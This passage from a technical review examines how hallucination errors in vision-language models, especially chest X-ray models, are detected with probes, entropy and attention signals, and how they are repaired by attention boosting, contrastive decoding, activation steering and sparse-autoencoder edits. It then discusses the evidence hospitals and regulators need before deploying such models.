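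The baseline, answer probability, did much better on other benchmarks. For PaliGemma, it scored higher than the probe on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs (0.892 against 0.795), and on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images (0.859 against 0.806). Across the three models and four benchmarks, the probe scored higher in 7 of 12 comparisons.

A linear probe's performance also depends on the layer. On LLaVA, it reached 0.956 at the best layer but only 0.620 at the final one. Mann and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with layer 31, the last in their numbering. The truth margin can't be used in deployment because calculating it requires the correct answer. Self-consistency needs no training but takes ten times as much computation, and about 9% of answers were still wrong when all ten samples agreed.

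### Does the signal cause the error?

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual features, even though its shape doesn't predict whether an answer is correct. They don't report a comparison with masking random patches, so some of the drop could come from losing 30% of the image, regardless of which patches were masked.

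Next, the researchers removed individual neurons (single entries of the activation vector) that a sparse probe had selected. Removing the top five from LLaVA lowered its accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, while removing five random ones had no effect. Removing the top five also lowered accuracy on object-identification questions from 100% to 91.7%. PaliGemma lost one point after the researchers removed 1,000 random neurons, about half of the layer they tested, and Qwen2-VL gained two points after they removed 2,000. They infer that LLaVA concentrates its reliability signal in a fragile late stage and that the other two models spread it widely.

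There is little evidence for that contrast. LLaVA's overall drop is four questions out of 200, and the tests of the other models used only 100 questions. Qwen2-VL started at 55.0%. If those were yes/no questions, it was already close to chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

These experiments also test whether the neurons affect the answer, which is different from whether they predict errors. A probe could predict mistakes very well by detecting that a film is blurred, but removing the neurons that encode blur wouldn't make the film easier to read.

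### Predicting an error before the first word

Self-consistency requires complete answers, but a probe can run as soon as the model has processed the prompt. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on eight models with 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks. GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained a hallucination, and its judgments matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a 200-answer sample.

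They trained small neural networks on three kinds of vector: the vision encoder's average output, the language model's vector at the last image token, and its vector at the last question token. For the two token vectors, the AUCs below are from the language model's final layer.

| Model | Vision encoder | Last image token | Last question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 |
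| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 |

The probe predicted wrong answers best from the last question token in every model except FastVLM. In Gemma-3, the probe's AUC at that token rose from 0.717 in the first layer to 0.925 by the middle of the network, and then barely improved. The probe takes 10–15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a typical answer. A system could use the probe's score to decline a question or pass it to a stronger model.

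The first column is the most puzzling, because the vision encoder's output doesn't include the question. A probe on that output can't distinguish a hard question from an easy one about the same picture. It can only learn which kinds of picture tend to lead to errors, which may be enough for a respectable AUC when a test set mixes several kinds.

Suppose half of a hospital's films are portable and the model gets 40% of those wrong, compared with 5% of the others. A detector that flags every portable film would catch 89% of the errors and flag 39% of the correct answers. Its AUC would be 0.75, although it couldn't separate correct answers from wrong ones among the portable films.

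Error rates in the *HALP* data vary even more, from about 6% to 47% depending on the type of question. On questions about time and video, which had the most errors, the last-token probes had an average AUC of 0.456, slightly worse than chance. They reached about 0.86 on general visual understanding and attribute recognition, so they must detect more than the type of question. But Kogilathota and colleagues split the pooled data at random, so the probes had trained on every benchmark they were tested on. The main results also don't compare the probes with answer probability.

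### Heads that return to the image

When a model writes out its reasoning, it may stop using the image for a while and then return to it. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, call this a visual revisit. If $c_t$ is the average attention to the image at token $t$, and $\bar c_t$ is its mean over the previous 16 tokens, the strength of the revisit is essentially

$$z_t=\frac{\max(0,\;c_t-\bar c_t)}{\bar c_t}$$

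If attention to the image has averaged 0.10 and jumps to 0.25, then $z_t$ = 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5. A head that attends to the image at a steady level therefore produces no revisits.

RECAP is a training method, but the paper also examines the ten heads that contribute most to revisits in each of three models. Linear probes on these heads' outputs predicted whether the next 20 tokens would be correct, with AUCs of 0.68 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.66 for InternVL3-8B, 0.67 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 0.67 pooled. Probes on ten random heads had AUCs of 0.53–0.55.

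These heads carry some information about upcoming errors, but far too little for a useful alarm. If the scores are bell-shaped, a detector with an AUC of 0.67 would have to flag about 59% of correct answers to catch 80% of wrong ones. In the example of 1,000 answers, it would flag roughly 610 answers instead of 260.

Kang and colleagues don't say that the random heads came from the same layers as the revisit heads, which cluster in the middle of the network. They also don't report how well the probability of the current token would predict the same errors.

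### Chest X-rays from a second hospital

The most relevant medical test used the simplest signal. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, fine-tuned MedGemma 4B on yes/no questions from MIMIC-CXR, an American collection, and tested it on 861 questions from PadChest, a Spanish one. They took the scores of "Yes" and "No" for the first token, converted the difference into a probability $p$, and calculated the entropy

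$$H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to zero as the model becomes certain. On PadChest, entropy separated wrong from correct answers with an AUC of 0.862, while answer probability performed near chance on POPE. The two results come from different models and questions, but the PadChest result shows that a single forward pass can provide a strong baseline.

The fine-tuned model was wrong on 8.6% of the PadChest questions. Withholding the 20% of answers with the highest entropy cut the error rate among the rest to 3.3%. Per 1,000 questions, that would mean withholding 200 answers, about 60 of them wrong, and leaving 26 wrong answers among the other 800.

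Entropy also predicted which answers would change when the question was reworded (AUC 0.823), but a high AUC on that task can be misleading. LLaVA-RAD, another radiology model, scored 0.95 before fine-tuning, when it answered "Yes" to about 90% of the questions. Its answers rarely changed, and the few that did were easy to identify.

The probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 11.1 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Dividing the score difference by a constant, called a temperature, reduced the gap to 3.6 points. For example, a score difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, which falls to 0.73 with a temperature of 2. This makes the model less confident without changing the ranking of its answers, but choosing the temperature required labelled PadChest questions.

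The best method also changed with the hospital. Averaging five fine-tuned versions of MedGemma gave the best results on MIMIC-CXR, but on PadChest the average could answer only 23.8% of questions while keeping errors to 5%, compared with 88.5% for the single model.

The study doesn't test whether a threshold chosen on MIMIC-CXR works unchanged on PadChest. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend resetting thresholds at each site, and the table of 260 flags supports this.

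Some products return only "present" or "absent", without a probability. For these, *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each answer agrees with a hospital's own labels. The study covers three models, six findings and three collections of films. Depending on the finding, 19% to 97% of the labelled films in MIMIC-CXR were positive. In the other two collections, no finding appeared in more than 10% of labelled films, so error patterns from one site were a poor guide to another.

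One of their estimators combines a few local labels with prior experience. If $y$ of $n$ local statements were correct, the estimated reliability is

$$\hat P=\frac{y+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like earlier correct and incorrect statements. Suppose 12 of 20 local reports of an effusion were correct, and the prior is worth eight correct and two incorrect ones. The estimate is (12 + 8) / (20 + 10) = 0.67. Every report of an effusion gets this same value, so it can't pick out the wrong ones, but it tells the hospital which kinds of statement to check most often.

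Even these estimates were overconfident, as their 95% intervals contained the later results only 87.0% of the time. The labels came from automated readings of radiologists' reports, so Yu and colleagues describe their results as agreement with those labels, not clinical correctness.

### Trained detectors on unfamiliar data

Hidden-state probes are more vulnerable to a change of data because they learn from labelled examples. *VIB-Probe* (2026) reports that the performance of an existing hidden-state detector, trained on POPE, fell by 32.4% on a benchmark of longer descriptions. The paper's own method was more stable.

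Trained attention detectors also transfer unevenly. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.778 and 0.867 for two LLaVA-1.5-7B detectors trained on POPE and tested on Pascal VOC, another photograph collection. In the opposite direction, the AUCs were 0.659 and 0.748.

Studies of text-only models differ on how well hallucination detectors work outside their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found near-random performance, while *ICR Probe* (2025) found average performance drops of only 9–12% for three detectors. A hospital therefore can't assume either outcome and has to test the detector on its own films.

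Detectors that read a model's activations are even harder to move to another model. In *CHORD* (2026), three detectors fell close to chance when applied directly to a different language model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found AUC losses of only 0.02–0.04, but its probe stayed on its original model, which read text written by another model. A similar setup might help with closed medical systems. An open model could read the film and the closed system's answer while a probe monitors the open model's activations. These text-only results don't show whether that would work with images.

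### Comparing a detector with answer probability

Answer probability, when it is available, takes almost no extra computation, so a trained detector such as a probe is useful only if it catches errors that probability misses. To compare the two, a hospital could take 1,000 labelled answers about its own films, 100 of them wrong, and have each method flag the 260 answers it rates most likely to be wrong. If probability catches 76 errors and the probe catches 80, the difference of four could easily be due to chance.

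Disagreement between sampled answers can be a stronger simple baseline than probability. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found that it worked better than token scores on a set of general-knowledge questions about images. Probability may also be less useful when the model reasons in writing before answering, since *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that this makes vision-language models overconfident. The comparison should therefore use the deployed system's prompt and, if the hospital can generate several answers per question, include agreement between them.

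The hospital should also compare the detectors on confident answers alone. In the invented case, the words "known left effusion" might lead the model to answer "Yes" with a probability of 0.98 on a healthy film. A probability threshold would let that error through. If the probe can separate right from wrong answers when the probability is above 0.95, using films from patients outside its training data, it can catch errors that the threshold misses.

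## Changing the model's internals to reduce grounding errors

A detector can withhold a wrong "Yes" about a healthy film, but a radiologist still has to read that film. Researchers also try to prevent the error by changing the model's computation while it runs, usually without retraining. Two such attempts were removing attention heads, as in CRAFT, and scaling down the "hallucination pathway". Four other types of repair are common: raising attention to the image, subtracting the predictions of a second run, editing a direction in the activations, and editing features found by a sparse autoencoder.

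Most tests of these repairs use photographs and two measures called CHAIR. The model describes each photograph, and software compares the objects in the description with those that people marked in the photograph. CHAIR-S is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. Neither measure counts the objects a description leaves out, so some studies add recall, the share of the objects in the photograph that the description mentions.

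### Raising attention to the image

If the words "known left effusion" take most of a head's attention, shifting some of it to the film might bring the answer closer to what the film shows. To do this, the software raises the attention scores of the image tokens before the softmax, which lowers the weights on the text. The rest of the model runs as usual.

*BOS Summary* (2026) lists several versions. PAI boosts every image token, VAF does so only in middle layers, and VAR moves attention from sinks to patches with useful content. *See Only When Needed* (2026) boosts each patch in proportion to its similarity to the latest word:

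$$A'_{t,j}=A_{t,j}+|A_{t,j}|\,w_{t,j}$$

Here $A_{t,j}$ is the attention score from word $t$ to patch $j$, and $w_{t,j}$ is their similarity. With a similarity of 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 3 and a score of −2 becomes −1. One risk is that the latest word may be wrong. If the model has just written "effusion" about a healthy chest, the method boosts attention to the patches most similar to that word.

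Extra attention also can't supply information that the patches lack, as when the fluid patch in the four-patch example had a value of (0, 0).

*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) compared PAI with a steering method called BRACS by having LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photographs. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring word.

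| Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 13.0% | 78.9% |
| PAI | 44.3% | 12.6% | 75.0% |
| BRACS | 40.0% | 10.9% | 77.3% |

PAI reduced the share of descriptions containing an invented object by 3.5 points, but it also reduced the share of real objects mentioned by 3.9 points. CHAIR-I, which accounts for the number of objects mentioned, barely changed. Much of PAI's gain may therefore come from naming fewer objects. Boosting attention can have other side effects. In *HaloProbe* (2026), an attention intervention on the same model made descriptions longer and decoding less stable.

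*Focus Matters* (2026) rules out changes in length by keeping the words of the original description fixed. It then measures how likely the model finds each invented object before and after an edit that replaces the values of tokens that receive little attention. Replacing them with an average value had a small but real effect, lowering the log probability of invented objects by 0.156. An object with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.51.

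### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time on a degraded input, such as a noisy copy of the film. The second run is supposed to show what the model would answer from the text and its habits alone, so that subtracting its scores leaves what came from the image. If $z_{\text{clear}}$ is a word's score with the clear film and $z_{\text{noisy}}$ its score with the noisy one, the new score is

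$$z_{\text{new}}=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{clear}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{noisy}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the film is healthy but the request mentions an effusion, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Word | Clear film | Noisy film | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| No | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.0 |

The probability of "Yes" falls from 0.62 to 0.38, so the model now correctly answers "No". The subtraction works only because the noisy film made the model favour "Yes" more strongly. If the noise had hidden everything and moved the model towards "No", the subtraction would have strengthened the false "Yes".

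*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced VCD, the version with image noise, and reported higher accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions about objects. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) then argued that such gains were misleading. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internals to find out why.

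A test of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions measured how far the subtraction in visual contrastive decoding (VCD) moved the margin between "Yes" and "No". When the model had answered "Yes", VCD moved the margin towards "Yes" by an average of 3.60 if the object was present and 3.32 if it was absent. It strengthened 96.5% of the false "Yes" answers. A version that adds a misleading instruction instead of noise moved these false answers only 0.17 towards "No", too little to change most of them.

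POPE accuracy can still rise under such a shift. LLaVA gave 3,453 correct "Yes" answers and 257 false ones. If half the questions were about objects that were present, as is usual for POPE, it missed about 23% of the present objects and reported about 6% of the absent ones as present. Pushing every answer towards "Yes" could therefore raise accuracy by recovering missed objects, even if the model also invented more. Bendre and colleagues also tried adding the same constant to every margin. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86% and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose it on the same questions they tested it on, which inflates its accuracy, but it contains no information about any image.

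Contrastive methods usually include a plausibility rule, which discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely word. The researchers tested this rule by itself on descriptions of 500 photographs. The table shows the CHAIR-S scores. SID is a contrastive method whose second run keeps only the least informative image tokens.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
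|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Plausibility rule alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on every model, and it doesn't need VCD's second run. The rule alone did better than the full methods, except for SID on LLaVA. Replacing VCD's subtraction with random noise of a similar size improved LLaVA's score from 57.2% to 51.4% (lower is better). This is strong evidence that the gains of these methods don't come from separating image evidence from habit. The layer-by-layer analysis covers only one model. Newer variants might do better, but they should have to beat greedy decoding.

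### Adding or removing a direction

Direction editing assumes that one direction in activation space corresponds to the behaviour a researcher wants to change. A simple version has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of examples that differ in that behaviour, such as accurate descriptions and copies with invented objects.
2. Run the model on both and save the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction $v$.
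4. While the model answers new questions, add a multiple of $v$ to each activation $h$, or remove the part of $h$ that lies along $v$.

The two edits are

$$h'=h+\alpha v\qquad\text{and}\qquad h'=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

If $h$ is (4, 2) and $v$ is (1, 1), then $h\cdot v$ is 6 and $v\cdot v$ is 2, so removing the component of $h$ along $v$ subtracts $3v$ and leaves (1, −1).

*Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* describes an early method that located objects with the logit lens and edited the model's activations to remove particular ones. This reduced invented objects, reportedly without harming general performance. The approach needs little data. *Revis* (2026), for example, computes its directions from 100 pairs. But if a hospital removed the direction for "effusion" on every film, the model would stop reporting real effusions too. To avoid this, the direction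 has to represent something like a lack of support in the image, or the software has to detect when to apply it.

BRACS aims to limit side effects by making only a minimal correction. In the earlier table, it lowered CHAIR-S by 7.8 points and recall by 1.6, a much better trade-off than PAI's. The paper reports that BRACS lowers both CHAIR scores without losing recall, but recall fell slightly in that result. On the hardest version of POPE, it raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.96 points.

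The decoding method also matters here. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* reports a CHAIR-S reduction of at most 9.4 points, under random sampling. Switching the unsteered LLaVA from random sampling to greedy decoding lowered CHAIR-S by nearly as much, 8.8 points, and raised recall by 5.8 points. As with gaze heads, a comparison with random edits of the same size would also help.

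### Sparse autoencoders

A single entry in an activation vector often contributes to several unrelated concepts, so changing it affects all of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few learned directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Khosravi's *Beyond Explainability*, a radiology resident's introduction to the subject, compares this to separating a muddled recording of several conversations into distinct voices.

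In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. GPT-4o described each feature after seeing text that did and didn't activate it. A language model then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. Of 16,384 features, only 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, roughly the level of guessing. Because GPT-4o saw no images, a feature it described as detecting pleural effusions might respond to the phrase in a report rather than to fluid on the X-ray.

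The researchers then steered single features on 7,906 studies and used a language model to judge how the reports changed. Strengthening the effusion feature changed both the intended content and something else in 27.4% of reports. No feature produced only the intended changes in more than 11.3% of reports. In one example, steering changed a report from no effusion to a small left effusion, although the film was the same. Steering controlled what the model wrote, but here it created a grounding failure. Steering a feature described as "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added a pneumothorax to another report.

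### Choosing features by their effect on errors

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) had more success by selecting features by the effect of removing them. They worked mainly with RadVLM, a chest X-ray model built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The SAE represents each activation of 4,096 numbers using at most 64 of 32,768 features. At each of four layers, the researchers found about 500 features whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They removed each feature in turn while the model wrote reports for 100 validation films. If errors fell, they put the feature on a list to suppress, and if errors rose, they put it on a list to boost.

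When the model writes a new report, the software sets the suppressed features to zero and doubles the boosted ones, turning the feature values $z$ into $z'$. It then adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the resulting change to the activation:

$$h'=h+\alpha\big[\text{decode}(z')-\text{decode}(z)\big]$$

Adding only the difference to $h$ preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose a suppressed feature has a value of 4 and a boosted feature a value of 3. With the $\alpha$ of 0.2 used for RadVLM, the edit subtracts 0.8 times the first feature's direction and adds 0.6 times the second's. Suppressed features therefore lose only a fifth of their strength.

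The main score, GREEN, uses a language model to compare each report with the radiologist's. It equals the number of matched findings divided by matched findings plus errors. On 3,314 test films from MIMIC-CXR, the edit raised GREEN from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne. Preparing the edit for RadVLM took about 27 GPU-hours, compared with about 350 for reinforcement learning. The edit slowed report writing by less than 5%.

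The error counts for RadVLM look like weaker evidence that hallucination was fixed. The researchers used the same features and settings on a second collection, IU-Xray.

| Error | MIMIC-CXR, before | After | IU-Xray, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 | 2,140 | 2,363 |
| Missed findings | 7,888 | 7,234 | 6,498 | 5,648 |
| All significant errors | 15,379 | 16,014 | 9,565 | 8,852 |

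False findings rose by 21% on MIMIC-CXR and total errors also rose, yet the score improved. This can happen because correcting a missed finding both adds a match and removes an error. Suppose a report has two matches and four errors, for a score of 2/6 = 0.33. If the edit recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, there are three matches and five errors, and the score rises to 3/8 = 0.38.

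Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and attribute it to the edited reports being more complete but repeating some stock phrases. The trade-off could be worthwhile if the additions were harmless, since missing a pneumothorax is worse than adding an unnecessary remark. But in one IU-Xray case, the original report was fully correct, and the edited one invented an effusion and collapsed lung tissue.

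It is also unclear whether the edit makes the model use the film more. Several of the selected features respond to standard wording, such as "The lungs are clear" or a list of negatives at the end of a report, so the edit may mainly change how the model writes. Some of the listed features have effects of about 0.09 errors per report, or nine errors across the 100 films, so they may have been selected by chance. Editing the same number of random features would show how much of the gain depends on which features are selected.

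Clinicians have checked little of this. The RadVLM study didn't label its features with clinical concepts, and it scored the edited model's reports with automatic measures. In Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, language models described the features. Ten of those features retained up to 87.8% of an image encoder's performance on later tasks. A thoracic radiologist reviewed 20 reports for *MAIRA-2* (2024) but did not check any features. Omissions accounted for 15 of the 25 corrections, so a repair that only removes false findings would not have fixed that model's more common error. Khosravi suggests comparing features with radiologists' annotations, which would be a good start.

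SAE edits can also make a model decline to answer. *Dr. No* (2026) steers features associated with abstaining or committing to an answer, and treats the result as a tradeoff between refusing unsupported questions and keeping correct answers to supported ones.

### Fewer false findings and more missed disease

The RadVLM edit reduced missed findings but increased false ones. Repairs that suppress hallucinations often do the opposite, which will look like an improvement in a study that reports only false findings.

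Shortening a report can make it less likely to contain an error without making the model more accurate at interpreting the film. If each statement has an independent 10% chance of being false, a report with ten statements has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, while a report with five has a 41% chance.

A model can also be biased towards answering "No". On Wang and Li's yes/no questions, Qwen2-VL correctly rejected 88.8% of absent findings but detected only 20.8% of those present. Its accuracy was about 35% because most of the correct answers were "Yes". The same two rates would give 82% accuracy on a benchmark where only 10% of the correct answers were "Yes".

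Combining models can also reduce false findings while increasing missed ones, without changing any model's internals. When Wang and Li required three of six models, rather than just one, to report a finding, the rate of false findings fell from 32.9% to 5.4%, but the rate of missed findings rose from 12.4% to 53.0%.

Suppose the hospital in the invented case tests a repair on 100 films, 40 with an effusion and 60 without.

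| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False effusions | 20 | 10 |
| Missed effusions | 5 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 78% |
| Effusions detected | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Healthy films cleared | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.1% | 76.7% |

False findings have fallen from 20 to 10 and accuracy has risen, but missed effusions have increased from 5 to 12. If a missed effusion does $w$ times as much harm as a false one, total harm changes from 20 + 5$w$ to 10 + 12$w$. The repair therefore increases total harm whenever $w$ is greater than 10/7, or about 1.4.

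Making the original model more likely to answer "No" might work as well as the internal edit. To test this, the hospital could raise the original model's threshold for "Yes" until it also makes only ten false reports. If it then misses 12 effusions or fewer, the internal edit is no better than changing the threshold.

### Tests that tell a repair from a shift

| Test | If grounding improved | If the model only says "No" more often |
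|---|---|---|
| Count missed findings | They stay level or fall | They rise |
| Recheck films the model had read correctly | Nearly all stay correct | Some correct "Yes" answers become "No" |
| Swap in a film with the opposite finding | The model gets both films right more often | It gets both right about as often as before, or less |
| Use the same settings at another site | Both kinds of error improve there too | The result depends on how common the disease is |

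In the 100-film example, the swap test reveals the shift. If errors on the two films are independent, the original model gets both right 0.875 × 0.667 = 58% of the time. The repaired model also gets both right 0.700 × 0.833 = 58% of the time, so its answers follow the fluid no more closely than before.

Rechecking films that the model had read correctly matters because averages hide new errors, such as the effusion added to an IU-Xray report that had been correct. This kind of check also revealed the harm from removing CRAFT's "brake heads". For written reports, the hospital should compare the edited report with an original of about the same length.

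At the second site, the hospital should use the same features, edit strength and threshold as at the first. With identical settings, RadVLM's total errors rose by 635 on MIMIC-CXR but fell by 713 on IU-Xray, perhaps because IU-Xray's reports are shorter. Testing on only one collection would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

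## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

A hospital, carmaker or regulator that receives an analysis of a model's internals can reject the model, restrict its use, add human review, monitor it, or approve it. Before choosing, it needs to know how strong the analysis's claims are.

| Claim about | Example from the invented case | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
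| One error | The words "known left effusion" caused this false "Yes" | Repeated runs on this film, with the words removed and with a control sentence | How often this happens |
| One model on one dataset | On upright films, 20 heads in this version are necessary for answers about effusions | Held-out films and many layer-matched random controls | Other versions, films and prompts |
| A deployed system | Radiologists who use this product miss no more effusions than before | Final reports from radiologists using the whole product on local patients | Other hospitals and later versions |

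Most studies of model internals support claims of the second kind. A deployed system also includes the software that uploads the film, the prompt around the question, the threshold for an alarm and the person who reads the draft. Any of these can fail while the attention heads work as the analysis describes.

### Evidence for each decision

| Decision | Evidence that justifies it | Common mistake |
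|---|---|---|
| Reject | Serious errors exceed a limit set in advance, or answers don't follow the image when text and image disagree | Waiting for an explanation of the errors |
| Restrict use | Errors are concentrated in a condition that software can detect beforehand, and results elsewhere are good | Assuming the remaining cases are safe without counting them separately |
| Add human review | Reviewers catch planted errors in realistic working conditions | Counting a reviewer's presence as a safeguard |
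| Monitor | The current error rate is acceptable, and regular checks would reveal a rise in time to act | Using monitoring to replace testing before use |
| Approve | The whole system meets its limits on new local cases, for missed and false findings alike | Relying on average accuracy or a plausible mechanism |

Rejecting a model takes less evidence than approving it. A hospital that finds 40 missed effusions in 200 films can refuse the product without knowing which layer lost the information about the fluid. Approval requires evidence that serious errors are rare, and a successful patching experiment can't provide that, because the model may process the next patient's film differently.

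Internal evidence is most useful for choosing a remedy. If the encoder doesn't capture fluid in patients lying down, rewording the question won't help, so the hospital should keep those films away from the model. If the encoder captures the fluid but a sentence in the request overrides it, changing the prompt may be enough. Either remedy still has to pass a test of the model's answers.

Human review is a weaker option in driving, where a person may have only a second or two to notice a missed pedestrian. A separate braking system could help, but the carmaker would need to show that the two systems don't fail together. If each misses 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss 1 in 10,000. If fog causes most of the misses in both systems, both could miss close to 1%.

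### What 300 cases without a failure can show

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent case, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in 300 test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails in 1% of cases would still get through 300 cases without a failure about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%.

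If only 30 of the 300 films show an effusion, a model with a perfect result could still miss up to 9.5% of effusions. Several films of one patient, or 300 video frames from one drive, are not independent cases. The test should also exclude any films used to choose the prompt, the threshold or the repair.

This becomes harder when a model writes whole reports. A draft can contain any of thousands of findings, each with a location and severity, and one developer says that testing every finding separately would be infeasible (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). Testing just 182 findings on 300 positive examples each would take 54,600 examples, though one scan can supply several.

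The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is paying for research on this problem. Cognita Imaging (2026) announced a $1.29 million contract to have several language models evaluate reports from about a million exams, with radiologists reviewing the important disagreements. The team will also draw smaller samples from these exams to see what a smaller study would miss. Cognita will build on its earlier work on GREEN, the score that rose in the RadVLM study even though total errors increased. Because Cognita makes report-drafting models, outside replication would be valuable.

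### When outsiders can't inspect the weights

A finding from a small open model is only a hypothesis about a commercial product. The relevant layers, important heads and error rates differed even between open models, so a buyer can't assume they will be the same in a commercial one. Failures may transfer better, since driving conditions that misled one model in REVELIO often misled others. A buyer can therefore use an open model's known failures as test cases for a closed one.

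A buyer can't repeat a vendor's internal analysis, but can still ask the vendor to predict the product's behaviour. If the vendor says that clinical history causes most false reports of effusion, it should predict which answers will change when the buyer removes the history, and the buyer can check those predictions on films the vendor hasn't seen. Correct predictions would support the explanation, although they wouldn't prove that the vendor has identified the right attention heads.

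The product's manufacturer may not have full access either. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many devices use another company's foundation model (a large general model that others adapt), and that manufacturers have limited information about its design and training data. An FDA discussion paper suggests that developers of these models could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about them. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says this information could include architecture, training data and updates. This could help the regulator, but hospitals wouldn't see the information.

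### Updates

Updating a model can change the errors that an earlier analysis explained. SimonMed (2026), a US imaging company, reports that fine-tuning a chest X-ray VLM on more than 150,000 of the company's exams raised sensitivity for lung nodules from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity. At those rates, the updated model would find 182 more of every 1,000 nodules but still miss 192. An analysis of why the original model missed nodules might not apply to those remaining misses, and the update could have introduced false findings with other causes.

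Changing the prompt, image processing or alarm threshold can have similar effects, even if the weights stay the same. After any of these changes, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same films and count both the answers that became wrong and those that became right. If the decision depended on a probe or a set of heads, someone with access to the weights should first test the same probe or heads, unchanged, on the new version, as with unfamiliar films.

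In the US, the FDA's final guidance of August 2025 lets manufacturers describe planned changes in advance and then make them under the existing authorisation, without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Because a hospital could therefore receive a changed model, its contract should require notice of each change and, if possible, the right to keep the old version until local tests are complete. Monitoring may also need to cover the underlying foundation model, not only the manufacturer's own model (Katten, 2026).

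### Products in use in late 2026

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, a Health and Human Services spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) also found no sign of such an authorisation. VLMs that draft reports are generative AI, yet some are in daily use.

| Product | Regulatory status | Evidence of use |
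|---|---|---|
| Cognita's chest X-ray model | FDA breakthrough designation, March 2026; not authorised | Radiology Partners practices use Cognita's VLMs under a research protocol |
| Aidoc's First Read | FDA breakthrough designation for four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, June 2026; not authorised | Aidoc customers use it in research studies |
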